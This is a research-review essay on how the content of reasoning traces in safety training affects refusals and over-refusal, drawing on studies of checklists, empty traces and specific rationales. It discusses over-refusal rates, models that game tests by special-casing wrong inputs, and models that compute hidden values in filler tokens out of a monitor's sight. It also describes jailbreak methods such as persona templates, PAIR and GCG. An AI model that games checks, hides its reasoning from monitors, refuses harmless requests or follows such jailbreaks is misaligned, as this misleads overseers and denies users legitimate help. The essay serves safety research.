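Deciding whether to refuse a request is usually more like the task in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Ross, Peters and Marasović, 2022) than like a long calculation. In that task, a model classifies whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "A couple play in the tide with their young son" contradicts "The family is sitting down for dinner". A human-written explanation is that the family cannot do both at once.

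As with a refusal, the model chooses between a few verdicts, and a reader can often reach the right one in a step or two. The main danger in both tasks is that the model relies on individual words and ignores the meaning. In the training data, words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" often accompany a contradiction, so a model can score well just by spotting them, much like a safety model that refuses whenever it sees "shoot". Ross and colleagues therefore measured accuracy on examples where such cues give the wrong answer, as XSTest measures refusals of harmless prompts that sound alarming.

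They trained several models on 1,000 examples with correct explanations, swapped explanations (which they call "shuffled") or none. The table shows BART-large's results, averaged over five runs, with the change in percentage points relative to no explanations.

| Test examples | No explanations (%) | Correct explanations | Swapped explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6 | +1.1 | −0.6 |
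| Small edits change the right verdict | 71.2 | +1.8 | −2.1 |
| Common cues point to the wrong verdict | 73.8 | +2.0 | −2.5 |
| The second sentence alone is misleading | 73.7 | +1.6 | −1.8 |
| Overlapping wording is misleading (HANS) | 50.2 | +0.4 | +0.9 |

The model did worse with swapped explanations than with none on every test except HANS, where it scored close to chance in all three conditions. The effects are small and some are uncertain. The 2.5-point loss on misleading cues has a standard error of 1.6 points, while for the 2.1-point loss on edited examples the standard error is 0.5 points. Three other models showed a broadly similar pattern, with losses of 0.2 to 5.6 points on the edited examples.

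These models gave their verdict before the explanation, so explanations could affect the verdict only through what the model learned in training. Ross and colleagues used the swap to test whether explanations merely act as regularisation, a constraint that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. If so, irrelevant explanations should also have helped, but they mostly did not.

Relevance seemed to matter even when the explanations were true. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, BART-large gained 2.2 points from explanations of why the right answer was right, and lost 4.1 points from explanations of why the other answers were wrong. The second kind was longer, but cutting it to the same maximum length didn't remove the loss. GPT2-medium gained a little from both kinds, so this finding depends on the model.

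More data could also reverse the benefit of correct explanations, which often made the models rely more on misleading cues when there were 50,000 or 100,000 examples. Wang and colleagues' open safety dataset has 1,000 examples and Jin and colleagues' has 500, so both fall within the range where explanations helped. But today's safety-trained models are mostly far larger than those of Ross and colleagues, which had at most 774 million parameters. In that study, larger models of the same family tended to benefit more from correct explanations.

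### Extra tokens, consistent patterns or necessary steps

A meaningless trace could help because each extra token between question and answer lets the model do more computation. Researchers test this with filler tokens, such as a row of dots, or with a special "pause" token that the model learns during training.

The early results were discouraging. According to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that commercial models gained nothing when dots replaced their reasoning. Pfau and colleagues then showed that small models could learn to use dots, but only with special training and on tasks whose parts can run in parallel. Goyal and colleagues found that pause tokens helped when models trained with them from the start, but results were mixed when the tokens were added only in fine-tuning.

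Large recent models benefit from filler without special training. Brauer and colleagues put dots or counting sequences between the question and the answer. DeepSeek V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, improved from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations, and from 54% to 72% on questions that required adding a number to a remembered fact, such as the age at which Mozart died. When a question needed two remembered facts, the gain was only three points.

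The model was computing over the dots. Brauer and colleagues could read intermediate results from its internal state at those positions, and when they copied that state from one problem into another, the model sometimes gave the first problem's answer.

Extra tokens alone cannot explain the results on swapped traces, though, because swapped traces did not beat answer-only training in iGSM or in Qwen3-8B. Valle and Reid (2026), in *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, tested the idea more directly with models of about a million parameters that had to find particular groups of brackets in a long nested string. The correct trace removes irrelevant brackets step by step. On one task, with a middle range of nesting depths left out of training, accuracy on those depths was 98% with correct traces, 81% with no trace and 4% with dots in place of the trace's content. Dots were worse than no trace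 in all twelve of their comparisons. But correct traces lowered accuracy from 40% to 22% when the test problems needed many more steps than the training traces contained.

Other work gives some support to consistency, the explanation that Valmeekam and colleagues favour. Brauer and colleagues found that scrambled sequences of numbers or letters helped about ten points less than ordered ones, although neither was related to the question. Chandra and colleagues improved a student model by having a language model paraphrase human-written solutions, which brought the wording closer to what the student would produce itself. Predictable text is evidently easier to learn from and to write. But the swapped iGSM traces were perfectly consistent in layout and still failed on longer problems, so consistency may be useful but not enough.

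The need for step-by-step computation fits more of the evidence. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, give a mathematical account of how traces could help with problems longer than any in training. A model that has learned single steps can solve a longer problem by applying them repeatedly. Suppose that a task takes T steps of k tokens each, and let Rᵢ be the model's expected loss on step i when all earlier steps are correct. They prove that the expected loss on the final answer satisfies

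R ≤ C × k × (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T),

where C does not depend on the number of steps. The intuition is that a chain fails only if some step in it fails. If a model gets each step wrong 1% of the time, a chain of 20 steps contains an error at most 20% of the time, even if the model has never seen a chain that long.

The argument requires each point in the trace to contain enough information to determine the next step, and Liang and colleagues found in experiments that tracking this information was crucial. A swapped trace contains the state of some other problem, so the model gets no practice at the steps it will need. When the training steps differ from those of the target task, the upper bound on error gains an extra term for each step, and swapping would make those terms large. Because this is only an upper bound, it explains why correct steps help with longer problems but doesn't prove that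 swapped ones must fail.

For safety, the effect of trace content then depends largely on how many steps the model needs to reach a verdict. Refusing to explain how to make counterfeit money probably takes very few. The iGSM models solved problems of up to four operations equally well with correct traces, swapped traces or none, so a plain harmful request might show no difference between good and bad training traces. The encoded request in OpenAI's example is more like a long iGSM problem, because the model had to decode it before applying any rule. Harmless requests with alarming words are closer to the examples in Ross and colleagues' tests, where swapped explanations made results worse even without a long calculation. These are predictions from other tasks, and a model that already refuses well before fine-tuning might behave differently.

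### Should anyone read a trace as the model's thinking?

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) draw a broader conclusion from the maze study and related work. They argue that researchers should stop calling these texts "reasoning" or "thinking", because those words imply that the texts show how the model reached its answer. Kambhampati also co-authored the maze study, the iGSM study and the question-answering study by Bhambri and colleagues, so the evidence is less independent than it would be if separate groups had run these studies.

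Part of their case concerns trace length, which people often take as a sign of effort. They took a model trained on complicated mazes and gave it 100 grids with a clear route from start to goal. It solved five and often wrote extremely long traces for the rest. They also cite a study in which seeing a trace, or a summary of one, made users who could not check an answer themselves more likely to accept it, whether or not it was right.

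As an alternative, Kambhampati and colleagues suggest treating a trace as an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to write for itself. If T is the task and A the added text, all that matters is that

P(correct answer | T + A) > P(correct answer | T).

This condition doesn't require A to make sense to a person. The paper points to attacks on safety training in which adding a string of apparent gibberish to a harmful request makes a model comply. It describes the idea as speculative. The idea is compatible with the iGSM results, because a correct derivation may well be the most useful addition to a long problem.

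Their claim is narrower than the title suggests. They accept that traces improve answers and that some may have a meaning people can understand, but they argue that no one should assume this meaning is there. The swapped-trace models only partly support that position, because the researchers had trained them to write irrelevant traces. Their results prove that a useful trace can be meaningless, but not that ordinary traces are. When the model trained on correct traces solved a familiar Wilson maze, its trace was valid 98% of the time.

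The main counter-argument comes from research on monitoring, in which a person or another model reads traces for signs of misbehaviour. According to Puduppully and colleagues, Emmons and colleagues found in 2025 that models struggle to evade a monitor when a task is too hard to do without writing out the steps. Korbak and colleagues, and later Shah and Dragan, argue that traces offer a valuable but fragile view of a model's reasoning, and that this view depends on training the traces to be useful rather than to look good.

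Brauer and colleagues found that when DeepSeek V3 wrote out its working on systems of equations, each intermediate value appeared in its internal state just before the model wrote it down. When the model wrote dots instead, its internal states held the same values spread across the dots, where readers of the output couldn't see them. This is some direct evidence that a trace can track a computation closely, and that a model can also compute without leaving a readable trace.

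Even a trace the model needs may be wrong. The iGSM models in the correct-trace condition saw only valid traces in training, but at 23 operations 32% of their correct answers came with an invalid trace. About half of those traces had no visible error in layout or arithmetic, and their mistakes could be found only by comparing them with the original problem. At 15 operations, only 0.5% of correct answers came with an invalid trace, so traces that are reliable on familiar problems may become unreliable on unfamiliar ones.

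Kambhampati and colleagues advise people to check the answer instead of trusting the trace. That works for a maze, where a program can follow the path and check whether it reaches the goal. Checking a refusal is harder, because deciding whether the model should have refused means applying the rules to the request, which is the same judgement the trace was supposed to record.

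## What happens when the safe answer is kept and the reasoning before it is changed?

Changing the reasoning can make a large difference. In the most direct test on safety data, a model trained on refusals with an empty trace gave unsafe responses to 63% of harmful test prompts, the same rate as before training. When the refusals followed a brief explanation, a checklist or a longer argument, the rate was between 4% and 7%. The model therefore needed some reasoning in its training data, but not much. The same study found that a trace can reach the right verdict and still teach unsafe behaviour.

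### Six kinds of trace before a refusal

Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2026, first version 2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned four open reasoning models on several versions of a safety dataset. They combined 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates to make 4,000 prompts. The templates are stock wordings meant to bypass a model's safety training, often by asking it to play a character. For each kind of trace, they collected responses to these prompts, discarded any that a classifier judged unsafe, and drew 1,000 of the rest at random. The classifier, ReasoningShield, reads both the trace and the answer. Every dataset also included 100 harmless prompts from XSTest, with traces and answers from DeepSeek-R1.

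| Kind of trace | Written by | Average length | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | DeepSeek-R1 | 566 | Whatever the teacher writes without special instructions |
| Safety-prompted | DeepSeek-R1 | 435 | Reasoning written after an instruction to watch for illegal or unethical requests |
| Improved | DeepSeek-R1 | 397 | Reasoning written after stricter instructions: refuse at once, ignore fictional framings, start the answer with "Sorry" |
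| Short | GPT-4o | 155 | A few sentences on why the request is harmful |
| Checklist | GPT-4o | 176 | A yes or no for each of eight kinds of harm |
| Empty | No model | 17 | Nothing, followed by a fixed one-line refusal |

The lengths appear to be in tokens and to include the answer, since even the empty version has 17.

Zhang and colleagues tested the models on 50 other harmful questions, asking each in three ways: as written, reworded to be persuasive (an attack called PAP), and reworded up to three times by an attacking model that sees the target's replies (an attack called PAIR). A second classifier judged whether each response was unsafe. The researchers measured over-refusal on 150 XSTest prompts not used in training. Each cell in the table below gives the average attack success rate over the three conditions, then the over-refusal rate, both in percent. The 7B, 8B and 32B models had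 learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's traces, and the 14B model is Qwen3-14B.

| Training traces | 7B | 8B | Qwen3-14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 63.3 / 0.8 | 60.0 / 2.6 | 60.0 / 2.7 | 52.0 / 2.0 |
| Copied | 38.0 / 2.7 | 36.0 / 1.3 | 58.0 / 2.7 | 31.3 / 0.7 |
| Safety-prompted | 14.7 / 5.3 | 10.7 / 5.3 | 13.3 / 6.7 | 7.3 / 4.7 |
| Improved | 6.7 / 6.7 | 6.0 / 5.3 | 6.7 / 10.7 | 3.3 / 7.3 |
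| Short | 7.3 / 12.0 | 6.0 / 6.7 | 12.7 / 6.0 | 1.3 / 2.7 |
| Checklist | 4.0 / 10.7 | 7.3 / 6.0 | 2.7 / 14.7 | 2.7 / 6.0 |
| Empty | 63.3 / 10.0 | 34.7 / 2.0 | 1.3 / 4.0 | 26.7 / 3.3 |

The improved, short and checklist traces did about equally well. With them, the 7B model gave 10, 11 and 6 unsafe responses out of 150 (6.7%, 7.3% and 4.0%), respectively. These differences are too small to rank the three.

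The gap between the three narrows further when over-refusal is counted. Averaged over the four models, the checklist had the lowest attack success rate of the three (4.2%) but the highest over-refusal rate (9.4%). The improved traces gave 5.7% and 7.5%, and the short ones 6.8% and 6.9%. The two rates add up to between 13 and 14 points in each case, so the checklist's small lead on harmful prompts may only mean that it made models more likely to refuse. The sum is 43 points for copied traces and 36 for empty ones, so those students were worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

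When Zhang and colleagues trained the 7B model without the 100 harmless examples, attack success fell to between 1.3% and 2.0%, but over-refusal rose to as much as 54.7%. The over-refusal rates in the table may be lower than they would be on unfamiliar prompts, because the harmless test prompts come from the same collection as the harmless training prompts.

### What the checklist contains

The checklist comes from Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning*. Their template first summarises what the user wants, then goes through eight categories based on OpenAI's usage policies, and ends with a decision. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o fill it in. One of their training examples, for a request to make the poison ricin, looks like this in paraphrase:

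| Category | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harassment | Yes, because instructions for making something harmful can be threatening |
| Hate | No |
| Illicit or violent acts | Yes, because making or using ricin is illegal and violent |
| Self-harm | Yes, because handling ricin could injure the user |
| Sexual content involving minors | No |
| Graphic violence | Yes, because the poison can kill |
| Misinformation | Yes, because false information about ricin could be dangerous |
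| Privacy | No |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that long or intricate reasoning does not improve safety much, and their results support this. A checklist has a fixed layout and no long chain of argument. But it also names the request and classifies it as a violent crime, which is most of what a correct rationale needs, so the results don't show that only the layout matters.

Some of the other entries are doubtful, since nobody in the example is being harassed and the user has not asked for false information. The student model may still learn from a checklist with a few wrong entries beside a right one, much as models trained on mathematics can still learn when some digits are wrong. Zhang and colleagues did not count the wrong entries or train a model on checklists that were wrong throughout, so their results do not show how much of the classification has to be correct.

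Zhang and colleagues' data may also contain a shortcut. Harmful prompts came with a checklist, while harmless ones came with a long trace in DeepSeek-R1's usual style, so a student model could learn to start a checklist whenever a prompt looked harmful and then refuse, whatever the entries said. But starting a checklist did not always lead to a refusal. In one failure they print, the trained model went through the categories for a question about breaking into a company's network, accepted the user's claim that it was for education, and answered.

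Yang, Shi and colleagues ruled out this shortcut in their own training data by giving harmless requests the same checklist, with "No" in every row, so that the layout could not reveal the verdict. They trained two ordinary chat models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on about 5,000 harmful requests plus harmless ones, with and without the checklist. The checklist appears in the visible answer, but it comes before the verdict, so it can serve the same purpose as a trace.

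The checklist helped most against attacks unlike those in training. It reduced the Llama model's compliance with harmful requests from 25% to 3% when they were translated into Malayalam, and from 23% to 2% when they were translated into Tamil. On the Mistral model, it reduced the success rate of GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply, from 88% to 38%. Persuasive rewordings, some of which resembled the training prompts, succeeded at most 4% of the time with or without the checklist.

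GPT-4o rated about 99% of the trained models' reasons for refusing as correct, so the models had learned to give accurate reasons as well as to follow the layout. However, the study only compared having a checklist with having none, so a checklist with wrong entries might have helped too. Yang, Shi and colleagues also used mathematics and general-knowledge tests to check for side effects, but these are less likely than XSTest to reveal over-refusal. When they removed the harmless training examples, the models resisted almost every attack but scored zero on both tests.

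### Why the empty trace worked on one model

A model trained to leave the trace empty when it refuses must decide to refuse before it has written anything about the request. According to Zhang and colleagues, such a model leaves the trace empty when it recognises a request as harmful. When it fails to recognise a harmful request, it may write an ordinary trace and then an unsafe answer. With a checklist, the model can restate the request before deciding, which may help when a jailbreak template hides the harmful part in a long story.

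On Qwen3-14B, the empty trace nevertheless gave the lowest attack success of any kind of trace, 1.3%, with only 4.0% over-refusal. A likely reason is that Qwen3 models have a built-in mode that skips reasoning by leaving the trace empty. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that four Qwen3 models were safer in this mode. The 32B version gave harmful responses to 7.6% of harmful requests with reasoning off and 23.1% with it on. In the 4B version, disabling the parts of the network that attend to the empty space between the thinking tags weakened the internal signal for refusal. If Qwen3-14B works the same way, training on empty traces strengthened an existing link between empty traces and refusal. The paper did not test that model, so this remains a guess.

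The same training seriously reduced performance on other tasks. Qwen3-14B's score on a set of programming problems fell from 63.9% to 25.9%, although its mathematics scores hardly changed. The 32B model's programming was unaffected, but its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 92.2% to 52.2%. Models can stop writing traces after fine-tuning on data that contains none, a problem that Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) study in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*. Missing traces might explain part of the damage, but it is hard to see why they would affect programming in one model and mathematics in another.

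Such differences between models are common in this kind of training. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) reports that fine-tuning on long safety traces gives inconsistent gains and generalises poorly across model families. A result from a single model, for or against the empty trace, is therefore weak evidence about traces in general.

### Refusals that keep looking for a way to help

Copied traces brought only a modest improvement on three models and almost none on Qwen3-14B, even though the classifier had judged every training response safe. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model label the traces for five risky patterns. Some traces never identified the harm, some went back and forth on whether to grant the harmful request, some included harmful details in passing, and some contradicted the answer that followed. The fifth pattern is weak vacillation, in which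 the trace rejects the harmful request but still explores ways to comply with the rest of the prompt.

In one example, a user asks how to hire a hitman and requests two replies, one from an ordinary assistant and one from an unhinged character called Hackerman. In the trace, the model recognises that it must not give real instructions, then plans how to write both replies in character without including anything harmful. Filtering with ReasoningShield removed most examples of the other patterns, but the share of traces with weak vacillation rose from 33% to 66%.

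Zhang and colleagues then trained the 7B model on three sets of 250 responses. With the ordinary filtered responses, attack success was 45%. Removing every risky pattern except weak vacillation did not lower it, but also removing weak vacillation reduced it to 21%. Only 6.6% of the original responses, or about 264 out of 4,000, were free of all five patterns, which is probably why the sets were small.

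This is the study's best evidence that the content of a trace matters. The responses all came from the same teacher, and the sets were the same size. A trace with weak vacillation still rejects the harmful request and may contain no false statements. The damage seems to come from the habit of considering how much of the prompt can still be followed, which a model could carry over to prompts where the harmless part is harder to separate from the harmful one.

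However, the filter may have changed more than the reasoning. The o3 judge was instructed to count planning to refuse in character, or in the format the user asked for, as weak vacillation. Removing those traces probably also removed answers that adopted the character or format, so the student may have learned partly from the answers. The filter may also have changed the mix of prompts, because templates that call for a character are more likely to produce this kind of reasoning. To rule out both explanations, an experimenter would have to rewrite only the vacillating passages and leave the prompts and answers unchanged.

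The result may also help explain why brief traces work. A trace of a few sentences has little room to discuss personas or alternative readings of the request, so the short traces and the checklist may succeed partly because they leave such discussion out, which would still be an effect of content. The improved traces support this explanation, since the main change to their instructions was a ban on considering other ways to fulfil the request, and they did better than the safety-prompted traces on all four models.

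### How much depends on the teacher

DeepSeek-R1 wrote the copied, safety-prompted and improved traces, while GPT-4o wrote the short ones and the checklists, so comparing a long trace with a short one in this study also means comparing two teachers. Zhang and colleagues partly checked whether the teacher mattered by changing it and keeping the same instructions, but only on the 7B model.

| Training traces | Teacher | Attack success (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
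|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | DeepSeek-R1 | 38.0 | 2.7 |
| Copied | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.0 | 8.0 |
| Improved | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Improved | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.7 | 13.3 |
| Short | GPT-4o | 7.3 | 12.0 |
| Short | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.7 | 8.0 |

Improved traces still do better than copied ones after the change, but their advantage shrinks from 31 points to 15. The near-tie between the improved, short and checklist traces is less certain, because changing the teacher alone roughly doubled the 7B model's attack success for both the improved and the short traces. That difference is bigger than any between the three kinds of trace in that model's original results. No teacher wrote both improved and short traces, and only one teacher wrote checklist traces.

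One way to avoid the problem is to train each student model on traces it generates itself. *ThinkSafe* (2026) does this by steering a model towards refusal as it generates the traces, so that the wording stays close to the model's normal output. It reports better safety with little loss of reasoning ability. An experiment on trace content could start from such traces and damage them in controlled ways.

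Two further differences affect all the comparisons. Zhang and colleagues drew the 1,000 examples for each dataset separately, so the prompts were not the same across datasets. They kept the verdict constant but not the wording of the refusals, which was a fixed sentence after the empty traces and whatever the teacher wrote after the others.

### Training on a single safety sentence

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEPATH*, reduced the training text much further. For harmful prompts, they trained models only to begin the trace with the sentence "Let's think about safety first" (eight tokens by their count), and did not train the rest of the trace or the answer. The sentence contains no act, rule or verdict, so any reasoning about the request has to come from the model.

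They compared this with two more conventional methods. Direct Refusal trains the model to write a fixed sentence declining to answer, followed by a refusal. SafeChain trains it on long, safe traces and safe answers. The table shows results for the same 8B model that Zhang and colleagues used. The first three columns give the percentage of harmful responses to BeaverTails (a set of harmful questions), DAN (a collection of jailbreak prompts) and PAIR. The last column gives accuracy in mathematics.

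| Training | BeaverTails | DAN | PAIR | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 36.2 | 82.7 | 95.0 | 90.4 |
| Direct Refusal | 16.5 | 66.7 | 88.5 | 86.6 |
| SafeChain | 34.0 | 57.0 | 91.3 | 86.2 |
| Safety sentence only | 7.7 | 5.7 | 26.3 | 84.0 |

The safety sentence worked far better than the long traces, after only 20 training steps on 40 harmful prompts and 40 mathematics problems. A training set evidently does not need correct safety reasoning to make a model safer. But the trained model still reasons about the request after the opening sentence, and it returned to that sentence more than eight times on average when facing PAIR, so the result does not show that a model can do without relevant reasoning when it answers. Adding the sentence after a user's prompt reduces harmful responses even without training, which suggests that it brings out an ability the model already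 has.

Jeung and colleagues also tried two other openings with the same training settings. One described the request as harmful, and the other declined to answer for safety reasons. They reduced harmful responses on BeaverTails further, to 2.7% and 2.0% respectively. But accuracy on MATH500 fell to 47.6% with the first and 75.8% with the second, because the models sometimes wrote the opening in response to a mathematics problem and then gave up. The model trained on "Let's think about safety first" could write that sentence in response to a mathematics problem and still solve it.

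The three openings are short fixed sentences in the same position, so this comparison comes fairly close to changing only the content. An opening that announces a verdict has a different effect from one that only raises the subject of safety. But all three are about safety, so we can't tell from this comparison whether an opening of the same length on an unrelated subject would also have helped. Behaviour on harmless requests was tested mainly with mathematics, science and programming problems, so a model might still refuse harmless questions that sound alarming.

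Training details can matter as much as the wording of the trace. Direct Refusal's fixed sentence means almost the same as the opening that declines to answer, yet 16.5% of responses on BeaverTails were harmful with Direct Refusal, compared with 2.0% with that opening. The two methods used different prompts, and Direct Refusal ran for 10,000 steps and also trained the model on the answer. Comparing whole training methods is therefore a poor way to judge the effect of their traces' content.

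### Good answers after bad reasoning

Studies on topics other than safety refusals give cleaner examples of traces that do harm even though every answer is acceptable. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one supplied test was wrong. A model can pass such a test only by cheating, for instance by writing code that returns the wrong answer for that one input. This is reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success without doing the task properly.

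Researchers first told a model to pass the tests no matter what, and it cheated 28% of the time. They then kept only honest solutions, checked them with another model and by hand, and removed the instruction from the prompt, as OpenAI removes the safety rules in deliberative alignment. After training on these examples, the model cheated more often than before on new problems from the same source. When they trained on the model's honest solutions without changing the prompt, it cheated less.

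The traces are the likely cause of the cheating. Half of them mentioned the tests, and 32% included a stated intention to pass them. One trace notes that a test expects the wrong minimum of three numbers and raises the option of adding a special case to get around it, but the final function is correct. Training on traces like this may teach the student to consider cheating without being asked to. Since its answers tend to follow from its reasoning, it would then cheat in some of them.

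Another possibility is subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up its teacher's tendencies from data that does not visibly express them. This effect is usually strongest when teacher and student start from the same model, so Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot before training. But every model cheated more than it did after training with the original prompt, so subliminal learning is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

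The dataset had only 146 examples, and the experiment did not include training on the solutions alone, so the effect could come partly from something in the code. Readers of the post pointed out the missing test, and its authors agreed that it would be valuable. The later paper *Recontextualization mitigates specification gaming* reverses the method. It generates responses under prompts that discourage misbehaviour, trains on them as if the prompts had permitted misbehaviour, and finds that models then game their training signals less.

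In a better-controlled experiment, Yan and colleagues changed the reasoning and measured the effect on safety. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the reasoning in long worked solutions to grade-school math problems, producing one version with lazy habits, such as looking for easy confirmation of a first guess or following only part of the instructions, and another with those habits removed. The traces were similar in length, and Yan and colleagues say the lazy ones neither led to wrong answers nor contained anything harmful.

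They trained eight models on each version and measured how often the models gave harmful responses to harmful requests. The lazy traces raised this rate by about 15 percentage points on average, compared with about 2 points for the cleaned-up traces. Seven of the eight models did worse with the lazy version, while OLMo2-1B barely changed with either. Mixtral-8x7B was an outlier, as its rate rose by 29 points even with the cleaned-up traces and by 36 with the lazy ones.

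The original and edited traces were similar in length and subject, so a longer pause before the answer cannot explain the difference. The edits changed how carefully conclusions were checked in the traces, which is closer to logical structure than to layout. They did not make a safety rationale false or irrelevant, and Yan and colleagues' main comparison does not include over-refusal. The result is still direct evidence that the quality of reasoning in training can change how a model handles harmful requests, even when the reasoning has nothing to do with safety.

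A trace can also limit the harm from training on bad answers. *Conditional misalignment (2026)* describes training on deliberately wrong answers, with and without the traces that came before them. A trace might explain, for example, that the user had asked for a wrong answer. Models trained with such traces were less likely to misbehave more widely. The paper predicted this result on the hypothesis that an innocent explanation changes what a student learns from a bad example. But an empty pair of thinking tags also helped, so the explanation cannot account for the whole effect.

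## Does the explanation have to name what is wrong with the particular request?

An explanation apparently doesn't have to name what is wrong with the particular request if the aim is only to block plainly harmful requests. But naming the requested act seems to help a model recognise harmless requests that sound alarming. The main evidence is an experiment by Kim and Kim, who compared rationales written for the particular request with generic ones. The checklist that worked well in Zhang and colleagues' study both named the request and classified it, so its success does not show whether something vaguer would also have worked.

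### Splitting a refusal into parts

Many safety datasets pair a harmful request with a stock refusal sentence, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", followed by a rationale. Kim and Kim found this pattern in 222 of the 256 responses they checked. They used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to put every response in this order, then made versions with only the refusal sentence, only the rationale, or both. The rationale-only responses never state that they are refusals. One model trained on them refused a question about blowing up a house just by explaining that doing so is illegal and dangerous.

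The same larger model then rewrote the rationales in two ways, neither of which changed which rule applies. For the generic version, it replaced each mention of the act with a phrase like "this kind of behavior" and removed hints about what the user wanted. For the specific version, it named the act wherever the rationale referred to it. On the request about counterfeit money, the specific rationale calls counterfeiting illegal, while the generic one calls "this kind of behavior" illegal. Both also mention severe penalties and a damaged reputation.

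Kim and Kim fine-tuned four base models (models with no instruction or safety training) of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each training set combined one version of the 256 safety examples with 1,024 ordinary instructions and answers. The tests included two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, and two sets of harmless requests that look harmful, XSTest and OKTest. The table shows the percentage of prompts each model complied with, first for Llama-3.1-8B and then for Mistral-7B.

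| Training response | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) | XSTest (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence only | 3 / 5 | 2 / 1 | 48 / 56 | 44 / 53 |
| Refusal sentence, then rationale | 2 / 1 | 2 / 0 | 39 / 49 | 41 / 55 |
| Rationale only, original wording | 2 / 4 | 6 / 6 | 71 / 75 | 60 / 77 |
| Rationale only, generic | 3 / 4 | 2 / 3 | 66 / 69 | 60 / 79 |
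| Rationale only, specific | 4 / 6 | 5 / 8 | 80 / 83 | 72 / 85 |

### What naming the act changes

Models trained on specific rationales answered more of the harmless prompts than models trained on generic ones in all eight comparisons (four models on two tests), by 6 to 17 percentage points. They also complied with slightly more harmful prompts in all eight, by 1 to 5 points. By attack success alone, the generic rationales would therefore have looked better every time. The results were similar when Kim and Kim replaced their automatic judge with GPT-5.1, although the differences on harmful prompts shrank to two points or less.

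Llama's attack success and over-refusal rates, each averaged over two tests, add up to 28.5 points with specific rationales and 39.5 with generic ones. The lower total could reflect better judgement or just greater willingness to answer. The harmful prompts in these tests are mostly blatant, so a model that became a little more willing to answer everything would answer many more borderline harmless prompts and hardly any more harmful ones.

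Another experiment by Kim and Kim helps separate these explanations. They took the trained Llama models and applied SelfCD, which reduces false refusals during generation. With SelfCD, the generic model complied with 6% of AdvBench and 4% of MaliciousInstruct, about as much as the specific model did without it. At that similar level of compliance, the generic model answered 73% of XSTest and the specific model 80%, but they were close on OKTest, at 70% and 72%. Greater willingness to comply therefore doesn't seem to explain the XSTest result by itself, though it could explain much of the difference on OKTest. When both models used SelfCD, the specific model led by 13 points on XSTest and 10 on OKTest.

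Jailbreaks would be a harder test of whether specific rationales make a model too willing to comply, but Kim and Kim ran jailbreak tests only on the versions with and without the refusal sentence. This gap matters more because compliance with plainly harmful requests rose slightly.

Another difficulty is that the generic rationales replace descriptions of many different acts with a few stock phrases. This makes the training responses more alike, so the experiment changes format as well as content. Repetition alone had a large effect, so a fairer comparison would use generic rationales whose wording varied as much as that of the specific ones.

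### How a stock opening causes false refusals

Adding a refusal sentence before the rationale cut Llama's compliance with harmless XSTest prompts from 71% to 39%. Compliance was 58% when the same kind of sentence was in the middle of the response and 60% when it was at the end. A rationale usually had an advantage over the refusal sentence alone when it came before the refusal, but had no consistent advantage when it came after.

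An opening phrase can make a model refuse more harmless prompts even if the phrase doesn't mention refusal. Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale in the safety examples, and Llama's compliance with harmless prompts fell to 44% on XSTest and 46% on OKTest. The other three models also answered fewer harmless prompts, although the effect was small for Qwen on OKTest. Since the phrase appeared only before explanations of why a request was harmful, a model could learn to write it whenever a prompt looked risky and then continue with such an explanation, as in training.

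Varying the refusal sentence only partly reduced the problem. With 15 different phrasings, Llama answered 55% of the prompts in both harmless sets, still fewer than the rationale-only version. Mistral also answered more harmless prompts, but its compliance with AdvBench prompts rose from 1% to 10%.

Kim and Kim provide the most direct evidence that stock sentences become attached to particular words. They used the keywords "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot", and made versions of the training data in which the refusal sentence appeared only when the request contained one chosen keyword, about 51 of the 256 examples. They tested each model on 50 harmless prompts for each keyword. Llama answered 72% of the harmless "shoot" prompts when the sentence was attached to "shoot", compared with 88% to 90% when it was attached to another word. The effect was smaller for "kill" and "money",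 at about three prompts out of 50. All the versions contained the same harmful requests, so the difference comes from where the stock sentence appeared.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes a similar problem in the prompts. A harmful request contains harmless wording too, and a model can learn to refuse in response to that wording. For example, removing "counterfeit money" from the request above leaves "Research ways to make", which could begin many innocent requests. The study found that harmless prompts the models refused were closer to such leftover phrases, in the models' internal representations, than harmless prompts they accepted.

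Kim and Kim also looked for signs of this inside Llama. They measured the entropy of the first token of the response,

H = −Σ p(t) log p(t),

where p(t) is the probability of each possible token t. Entropy is zero when the first token is certain and rises as the model spreads its probability over more options. On XSTest, average entropy was 0.84 after training on rationales alone and 0.25 after training with the refusal sentence. On harmful prompts it was 1.11 and 0.04. An entropy of 1.11 corresponds to an even choice between about three tokens, while 0.04 means that the model had almost settled on its opening.

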